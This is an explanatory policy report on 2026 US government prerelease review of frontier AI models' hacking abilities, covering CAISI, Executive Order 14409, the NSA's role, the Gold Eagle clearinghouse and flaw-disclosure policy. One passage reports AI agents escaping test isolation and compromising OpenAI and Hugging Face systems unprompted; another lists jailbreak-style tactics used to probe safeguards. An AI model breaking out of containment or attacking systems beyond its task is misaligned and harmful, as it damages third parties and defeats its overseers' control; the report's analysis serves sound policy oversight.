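# Federal research teams and prerelease review for frontier AI cyber capabilities

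## What are these two tools, and why did Washington turn to them in 2026?

Prerelease review is government testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it widely. In the United States it began as a small programme inside the Commerce Department. In 2026 the White House made it national policy, mainly to learn how well the newest models can break into computer systems. Federal agencies also use early access to the models for their own research. A government-priority research team is a dedicated federal team that has early or reserved access to such models and works on questions the government sets. The term describes this kind of team and is not the title of an office.

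Both tools start when a developer hands over a model early. A prerelease review assesses what the model can do, how much harm it could cause in the wrong hands, and therefore who should get it first. Developers submit their models voluntarily, whereas a restaurant must pass a fire inspection before it can open. A research team uses the model to make something else, such as a repaired program or a stronger method of encryption, and is not responsible for judging whether the model is fit for release.

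The same work can serve as both evaluation and research. An evaluator who tests a model by asking it to find flaws in a web browser also gets a list of browser flaws. Official documents also combine the two. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, promised both "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its May 2026 announcement of new agreements with three developers. A national security memorandum that President Donald Trump issued in June directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships could include security research that the companies could not do alone, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical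 specialists in federal offices.

Joint research with companies falls short of a standing federal team with its own agenda. Jim Mitre comes closer to arguing for one in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He urges Washington to build a "conversion machine", the institutional capacity to assess breakthroughs and turn them into security capabilities before rivals do. He expects private firms and academic researchers to make most of the discoveries using commercial models, and he expects the results to spread quickly to other countries, so the government would have an advantage only until they spread.

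### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as new models are released. These models read and write code as well as ordinary language, and they can carry out long tasks with the same software tools as human programmers. A model's cyber capability is its ability to find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems, including weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

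A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length of what a user types. The missing check is the vulnerability. An attacker who sends 10,000 characters can overwrite the neighbouring memory and, with carefully chosen characters, make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. That input is called an exploit. A patch is the correction, in this case a line or two of code that rejects any name over 100 characters. It protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

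Attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both have to read the code, find the flaw and write an input that triggers it. Defenders need this working exploit to convince the programmers that the flaw matters and to confirm that the patch stops it. The difference is that defenders report the flaw to the software's maker, while attackers use it to break in. A developer therefore cannot easily build a model that is skilled at defence but useless for attack. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whoever types it, so controlling who gets the model, and when, is more dependable.

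AI companies make this argument themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use new models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise counts AI systems among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Both companies sell these models, so they have a commercial interest in presenting early access as a public good. But the reasoning about timing does not depend on their word, because finding a flaw may take hours, while patching it on millions of machines takes weeks or longer. Whoever has the better tool first can use that interval.

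### The decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic's decision not to put its Mythos model on general sale brought this problem to the White House. The company announced Mythos in April 2026 and described it as "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity. Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported for CNN that Anthropic restricted access to a group of approved organisations and briefed senior US officials on what the model could do.

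Results from the restricted programme, which Anthropic named Project Glasswing, explain the caution. Within the first month, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found, according to R&D World (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days, in every major operating system and browser, and it wrote working exploits without human help. Mozilla's programmers repaired the 271 Firefox flaws, but the total of 10,000 counts flaws that the model flagged, and someone still had to confirm each one, write a patch and distribute it. The results are impressive for defence, but they also give a fair idea of the flaws an attacker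 with the same model could have chosen from.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement and spoke of a "step function change" in capability, according to Horizon. Before the release, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned technology executives about the security of their models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

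Mythos's influence on the later policy is partly a matter of inference. Gold wrote that the model helped prompt the White House to weigh a formal review, which is probably right. Government testing of unreleased models was already two years old, but Mythos raised the level at which officials dealt with it. The administration had favoured light regulation, and the president had called warnings about AI a "hoax", but officials now had evidence that one company's private judgement was keeping a powerful hacking tool from general release. The compromise was a voluntary process. Horizon, drawing on press reports rather than official texts, credits White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles with pushing for the voluntary approach and says that David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, intervened to delay an earlier version of the order.

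Faster releases added to the pressure. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier models at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Officials at one point considered asking for access 90 days before release, which is longer than the 2026 gap, but settled on up to 30 days.

Then, over the summer, AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) broke into real companies. In one case that OpenAI has described in detail, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Until then the main worry had been that a person would misuse a model, and the incident added the worry that a model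 might go beyond its task. The incident also matters for prerelease review because OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and NIST reports that developers often give government evaluators models in the same condition.

### Chronology

- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic launch testing partnerships with the Commerce Department. Both were still running, under updated terms, two years later, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
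- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos and withholds it from general release.
- 5 May 2026: Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By this date it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public has never seen.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which provides for voluntary, partly classified assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities.
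- 12 June 2026: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick uses export controls, a compulsory power, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence research institute, treats the letter as a possible sign of wider controls to come.
- By 4 August 2026: The White House finalises the procedure for carrying out the order's reviews, known below as the August framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, places this weeks after the agents' break-ins. The government has not published the text, and many details remain confidential, as Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported.
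- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary safety commitment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the six as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy on AI.
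- By 16 October 2026: The Force starts work against a 120-day deadline and tells AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- 2 December 2026: Three federal cyber bodies confirm that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) summarises their joint statement, in which they see no immediate and widespread threat.
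- 5 December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic state jointly that their researchers found such weaknesses independently. The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported.

The "SI" in some of these titles stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump adopted for artificial intelligence in September 2026. Federal agencies have since started using it too.

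### The federal bodies involved

Accounts of the two tools repeatedly mention seven bodies. This report relies mainly on Horizon's guide for their roles in June, and on press reports for their later roles.

- CAISI tests commercial models for national security risks and serves as the developers' main point of contact in government. Commerce had renamed it CAISSI by November 2026.
- The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. Its director decides which models fall under EO 14409.
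- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and it reportedly led much of the drafting of the order.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.
- The Treasury, traditionally responsible for the security of the financial sector, shares the lead on the review procedure and runs a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI uncovers.
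- The Energy Department's national laboratories operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.
- The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the others and reports to the president and Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three other senior officials.

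This division of labour changed during the year and may change again. On 5 May NIST presented CAISI as the centre of government testing. Four weeks later Trump gave the deciding role to the NSA and left NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as one of several bodies that the others consult. OpenAI and others objected that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency. In October the Force began considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said officials would not "sit around and wait" for the companies' own reports, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

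Capacity is part of the reason for the shift. The Star put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million and the British institute's government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. The British figure may cover more than one year, which would narrow the gap, but The Star also describes the British institute as larger. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies can bring to rigorous testing. ONCD has a few dozen employees, and CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the year before Horizon's guide appeared. By contrast, the NSA has one of the government's largest pools of technical cyber talent, and the national laboratories have scientists, supercomputers and secure buildings. A federal team doing serious research with a frontier model would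 find most of what it needed at the NSA and the laboratories, which both do much of their work in secret.

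## What would dedicated federal research teams do with a frontier model?

Federal staff with early access to a frontier model could measure its cyber abilities, use it to find and repair software flaws, use it to attack encryption, test the safeguards its developer built, or adapt it for intelligence and military operations. No published order gives all five jobs to one team. Agencies already do parts of this work, the president has ordered more, and some ideas exist only as proposals from outside government.

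### Measuring what a model can do

Evaluators start with the model, often a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced. They give it hacking problems and record which ones it solves and how much help it needs. They then assess how useful the model would be to an attacker and report to the officials who decide how to treat the model. The developer also receives the assessment if those officials see fit.

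CAISI already does this work, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It also tests models that developers haven't submitted. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a joint evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and that anyone can download, run and modify. In preliminary tests, Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models but stronger than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Results like these help officials judge how long an American lead in finding flaws might last.

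The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of EO 14409, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a second, classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then uses it to decide which models the order covers.

### Finding and repairing flaws

To find flaws in software, the team gives the model a program's source code, or a connection to a running network, and ordinary testing tools. The model identifies possible flaws. Staff try to reproduce each one, discard the false alarms, find out who maintains the software and, if they can, draft a patch. They then send the maintainer a report and a demonstration that the flaw is real.

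The most visible effort is Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse that EO 14409 ordered and the government launched on 14 July. It collects and checks reports of flaws and removes duplicates, which accumulate when several organisations run similar models over the same popular code. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that reports meeting the disclosure rules then become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing system for working with software makers. National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that White House officials said closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws through the clearinghouse.

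It is unclear how much Gold Eagle has repaired. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no count of patches. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not named the agency that would run the clearinghouse from day to day or explained how it would protect the data. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

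Intelligence agencies have also used Mythos to test the government's own classified systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, describes a joint exercise with Anthropic. An unnamed US official said the model identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. The difference between the two accounts matters because other defences can stop an attacker from reaching a flaw. The NSA declined to comment, and the official's narrower account is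 safer to rely on.

The NSA can require action on these classified networks, not just ask for repairs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) confirms the agency's director as "National Manager" for national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The NSA may examine such a system for weaknesses after notifying the chief information officer of the agency that owns it. If it finds a substantial threat, it may issue an emergency directive ordering the agency's head to act, whereas a power company or hospital with the same flaw would receive only advice.

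Repairing flaws is the slow part everywhere. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security firm's commentary on Federal News Network, reports that under 1% of the flaws Mythos discovered had been fully patched by June. The firm sells flaw-finding services, and its figure is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox, which alone would be nearly 3% of the 10,000 serious flaws that Mythos's early users reported. Even a 3% repair rate would leave about 9,700 of those flaws unpatched.

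### How short the time for patching can be

Once a software maker releases a patch, owners need to install it before attackers use it to find the flaw. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, see which check the programmers added, and write an exploit for machines that have not been updated. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers suspect attackers now use AI for this. In one case from the researchers' data, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access to their systems. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

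In the same data, monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, but the researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. A federal team that could predict which flaws attackers would exploit would save far more effort than one that only found more of them. Flaws found by AI deserve particular attention because half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think this is largely because research programmes tend to use AI agents on sensitive infrastructure.

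### Testing encryption

A team testing encryption would give the model the published description of an algorithm, or the software that implements it, and a large amount of computing time. The model would look for a mathematical shortcut that recovers the secret key faster than trying every possibility. The result might be a working attack or, more often, a better estimate of the resources an attack would require. The NSA would need this result for classified systems, where NSPM-12 makes its director the authority on codes, and NIST would need it for the civilian standards it publishes.

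No public order directs a federal team to use frontier models in this way. The known advances of 2026 came from the companies' researchers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming its sources, that the administration reacted by asking the laboratories to pause. Any similar research inside the NSA would be secret.

### Testing a developer's safeguards

A team needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure its raw ability, and the version customers will get, with refusals and monitoring switched on, to test the safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the team acts like an attacker. It disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, splits it into innocent-looking pieces, or tries to copy the model by distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The developer receives a list of the tricks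 that worked and can fix the weak points before release.

Some of this work is under way. Microsoft told Reuters (*Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*) that its staff and government scientists would test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours" and would build shared datasets and procedures for those tests. CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also cover research into reducing risks.

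The White House's June memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders a broader version. It directs the NSA and three partners to help willing companies secure their most advanced technology, and the threat it names is distillation. The agencies and companies may choose among joint attack exercises, shared intelligence about hackers, help with vetting employees and stronger data centre security.

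### Intelligence and military uses

The model would run on a classified network and analyze material the government already holds, such as intercepted messages or records of activity on a foreign network. Analysts and commanders would receive the results. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the NSA's cybersecurity chief as expecting work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". A hacking unit could also ask the model for exploits and keep them for its own operations.

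The government has moved quickly to get commercial models onto these networks. Shortly before CAISI announced its new agreements in May, the Pentagon said it had reached deals with seven AI companies for its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Rudd set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to study how commercial models could run safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, says a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential to offensive and defensive operations. How far offensive units already rely on frontier models is not public.

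At an event in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was in talks with leading developers to get "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* connects the talks both to the voluntary testing under EO 14409 and to the fact that the agency wants to buy and use better tools. The NSA could use a service that the developer hosts, run a copy in a government-controlled environment, or use a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that one had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, notes that he also did not say who was taking part in the testing programme. "All the models" could therefore mean every product on the market, every model awaiting release, or both. In December, VandeHei reported that the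 NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, which suggests that it had access to at least some of them by then.

### What the June memorandum assigns

NSPM-11, dated 5 June, spreads the national security work across several agencies. The following assignments are the most relevant to research with frontier models.

| Who | Assignment | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, Pentagon, Energy Department and director of national intelligence | Form security partnerships with willing AI companies | 3 October |
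| The same four | Start exchanges of data and models for shared missions | 3 October |
| Pentagon (through the NSA) and director of national intelligence | Submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security | 3 October |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Change purchasing so that staff quickly get the newest models from several suppliers | 3 October |
| White House science adviser and budget office | Plan computing for national security agencies, including secure facilities and an AI test range | 3 September |
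| Energy Department | Develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science programme | No date |
| Director of national intelligence | Give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI | No date |
| Office of Personnel Management | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October |

The memorandum also called for a classified annex by 3 September, so the public list is incomplete. Commerce is not on it, which leaves CAISI's evaluators outside the government's main plan for AI in national security.

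The Energy Department's national laboratories have a smaller role in cyber work than their resources would suggest. Horizon names Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain nuclear weapons, as possible sites for classified evaluations, and points to the supercomputers at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The laboratories also work for other agencies, so the NSA or CISA could pay them to run a project. But the Genesis Mission covers national security in general, and neither the order nor the memorandum gives the laboratories a cyber assignment of their own.

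A standing research centre is still only a proposal. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a new federally funded research and development centre, the legal form the government uses for many of its outside laboratories. The centre could coordinate repairs and keep records of cyber breaches. CSIS suggests inviting the national laboratories to compete to host it. The same kind of body could study frontier models with protected access to their training data, algorithms and parameters. It would come closest to a government-priority research team, and would have deeper access than an agency that can only query a finished model.

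### Repair the flaw or keep it

When a federal team finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, it can tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everyone, including adversaries, or it can say nothing and let an intelligence agency use the flaw to break into foreign systems. If it says nothing, every American who runs the same software stays exposed. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret, along with a tool that exploited it. Someone stole the tool and published it in 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used it to lock up computers around the world, including those of British hospitals.

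The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake. An agency that discovers a flaw sends it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they object, specialists from both sides try to reach agreement. If they can't, the dispute goes to a review board that includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

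The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the intelligence the flaw could yield and whether the government could get that intelligence another way. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the charter's goal is to notify the software's maker within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

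Frontier models strain this arrangement in two ways, the first of which is the volume of flaws they find. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the process had led to 39 disclosures in 2023, ten of them flaws that officials had already considered in earlier years. A board that debates each case individually could not handle even a small fraction of the flaws that Mythos flagged in its first month. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge in discovered flaws requires the government to change how it retains flaws for offensive use.

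The other is rediscovery. A secret flaw is valuable only until someone else finds it, and a yearly review makes sense only if that usually takes a while. If a rival's model is likely to find the flaw within three months, keeping it secret allows about three months of spying, after which both sides can use it while American systems are still unpatched. CSIS therefore recommends that the government keep none of the flaws it finds during prerelease review, and use its lead of a few months to get them fixed. Google.org paid for the CSIS study, and Google, which makes widely used software, would benefit from such a rule. But the evidence on rediscovery supports the recommendation. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new flaws in real software with Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Google told Congress that less sophisticated models can also find flaws when attackers combine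 them with purpose-built software (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It had caught criminals who used AI to help weaponize a zero-day, and it worked with the software's maker to patch the flaw before they could use it widely.

An intelligence officer could reply that some targets are worth exploiting even if access lasts only three months, and that a team with the best model can replace each flaw it loses. That argument is stronger for an obscure system that only a foreign military uses than for a browser or an operating system on millions of American machines. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) raises the possibility that defenders with AI may instead repair flaws so fast that governments have fewer left to use.

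What happens to a flaw may also depend on who finds it and how. The 2017 charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process does not require agencies to submit flaws found in open, unclassified research for review, so CAISI could send such a flaw straight to repair, while the NSA would have to submit the same flaw. The charter also recognises that agreements with private companies can limit what the government may do with a flaw. EO 14409 lets developers set conditions on use and nondisclosure when they hand over a model, and these could in principle forbid the NSA from keeping secret any flaws the model finds. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

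### Should testing and hacking share an agency?

The NSA is both a likely user of a model's discoveries and the body that decides which models EO 14409 covers. The main argument for this arrangement is skill. People who break into well-defended networks for a living know which of a model's techniques are new and which would fail against a real target. They also know secret techniques that an outside tester would not think to try, and can check the model against them. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test top models and handle an encryption emergency. That is too strong about testing, since CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models. But nobody at Commerce can match the NSA's experience of attacking real systems.

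The case against it is that the agency's interests would be divided. An agency that collects intelligence through unrepaired flaws has reason to keep some of them open, and to want a powerful model for itself before defenders get it. If Ofonagoro is right that AI will shrink the supply of exploits, the NSA would also be judging products that could make its own tools useless. Software companies might hesitate to share their code, and developers might hesitate to share their models, if they could not tell which part of the agency would receive them. Even when acting in good faith, officials who value intelligence will weigh a close case differently from officials whose only job is defence.

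In 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive operations in 2016, reasoning that each side learns from the other, and then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. UK AISI is a partial counterexample, since it sits in a civilian science department and still published its findings on Mythos within days. But being in a civilian department does not guarantee independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes requests that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office.

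The NSA's skill is a good reason to have its specialists run tests, but a much weaker reason to let the agency decide what happens to the flaws they find. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center already helps CAISI with evaluations, so agencies can share expertise. A fixed rule that flaws found in prerelease review must go to repair, as CSIS proposes, would remove much of the conflict without moving anyone to a new office, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether a secret agency had followed it.

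### Money, staff and computers

CAISI's budget limits what a civilian team could take on. Even if UK AISI's $480 million in funding covers four years, it comes to $120 million a year, twelve times CAISI's $10 million. At roughly $250,000 per specialist, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

CAISI's leadership has been unsettled too. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran its predecessor under President Joe Biden, later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, and Chris Fall was director by May 2026. CISA is much larger but has had a worse year. It lost about a third of its staff, was on its third acting director by June, and faced a proposed budget cut of $500 million. ONCD also lost some of its few AI specialists.

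Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's Fort Meade headquarters, but the number who can test a frontier model is not public. Clearance requirements further limit who can do the work, because an AI researcher hired from a company cannot use a classified benchmark until the government has investigated his or her background. EO 14409 expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers. Access to computing is less certain. The memorandum orders a plan for secure facilities and a test range, but both depend on money that Congress has not yet provided.

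Companies can fill part of the gap. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst who described CAISI's shortages to Gold, also said that the new agreements could make testing easier by bringing in more resources. Developers have the computers that run their models and engineers who know how to get the best results from those models. If a company hosts the model and supplies the computing, a small federal team can run tests it could not afford alone, and taxpayers do not have to pay for duplicate equipment.

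Using a model hosted by its developer makes evaluators dependent on that company. The company controls which version they see and how much computing they get, and it could monitor their queries. A team that looks for flaws in classified systems can hardly accept that. Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the research. After the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives protested that defenders had lost valuable tools.

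For AI systems that the government adopts, NSPM-11 criticises earlier reliance on single suppliers and directs agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially change a system on which their missions depend. A research team could get similar protection by running its own copy of a model on government computers. The NSA or a national laboratory might be able to do that, but CAISI, with $10 million a year, would still have to borrow the computers.

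## How does a prerelease review run, from submission to release?

A developer can submit an unreleased model to the US government through an agreement with CAISI or through the newer cyber assessment under EO 14409. The order is public, but the August framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders know the framework's steps only from journalists' accounts of private briefings.

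The best-documented case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI made generally available on 9 July 2026 after two weeks of access for selected organisations only. Officials and OpenAI improvised that review before the August framework existed, so it shows how the two sides behave in practice but not what the framework requires.

### The two channels

Under the 2024 agreements, CAISI's predecessor offered OpenAI and Anthropic advice on making their models safer in return for access to them, SC Media reported at the time. Commerce has since revised the terms to match the Trump administration's AI policy. The table compares the agreements with the assessment under EO 14409, using official texts and OpenAI's description of CAISI's tests.

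| | CAISI agreements | EO 14409 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Models | Any that a participating developer offers | Those that the NSA's director designates as covered |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model |
| Methods | Tests in ordinary or classified settings, plus joint research | A classified benchmark |
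| Choice of early users | No published role | The government helps the developer choose |

The order requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process. It does not mention CAISI, and the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model. But the same people may work on both the order's review and CAISI's tests, because NIST allows evaluators from across government to join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Just before officials briefed the industry in August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

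The new channel therefore probably uses CAISI's methods, and perhaps its staff. No public source shows whether a developer makes one submission or two, or whether the NSA can rely on CAISI's results. If the NSA cannot, two teams may run similar hacking tests on the same model in the same month.

### How a developer learns that its model is covered

Because the benchmark is classified, developers cannot check their own results against the threshold. The order instead lets them ask the government about models still under development. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect to do so. The agencies then assess the model, and the NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.

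The order provides for up to 30 days of access to covered models, but the NSA cannot know whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. Some testing must come before the designation, and the order sets no time limit for that testing. A developer could in principle wait weeks for an answer before the 30 days begin. It is not known whether the August framework limits this wait.

Developers asked the White House for as much clarity as possible before the August briefing so that they could plan, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios' reporting. The White House intends to share its review criteria only with the developers and researchers who need them. Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, wants the government to publish at least the kinds of capability that trigger a review. De Mooy (2026) argues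 in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will trigger a review.

Another objection is that the NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. But adding an assessor would take time, and the process lasts only 30 days.

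There is no public sign that the NSA ever designated GPT-5.6 as covered. The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold, and OpenAI released the model three weeks before that deadline. Its review began when ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

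### What the developer hands over, and when

The order's text, as published by the White House, refers only to "access", so the developer could either host the model for officials or give the government its parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, to run the model itself. The order subjects either kind of access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework.

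Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cites people briefed on the framework, who said that only a limited number of government employees would have access to the models. The models would sit in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who used them. This suggests that the government will hold copies of the models, but the description could also fit a secure connection to a developer's computers.

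Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the public release, according to the same account. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, because further training can change its abilities, but less sense for testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers several early versions of its safeguards so that they could find weaknesses before customers depended on them. A serious weakness found a week before launch forces the developer to choose between a rushed repair and a delay. It would be better to submit safeguards early and the model late. CAISI's agreements allow this, but nobody outside the process knows whether the August framework does.

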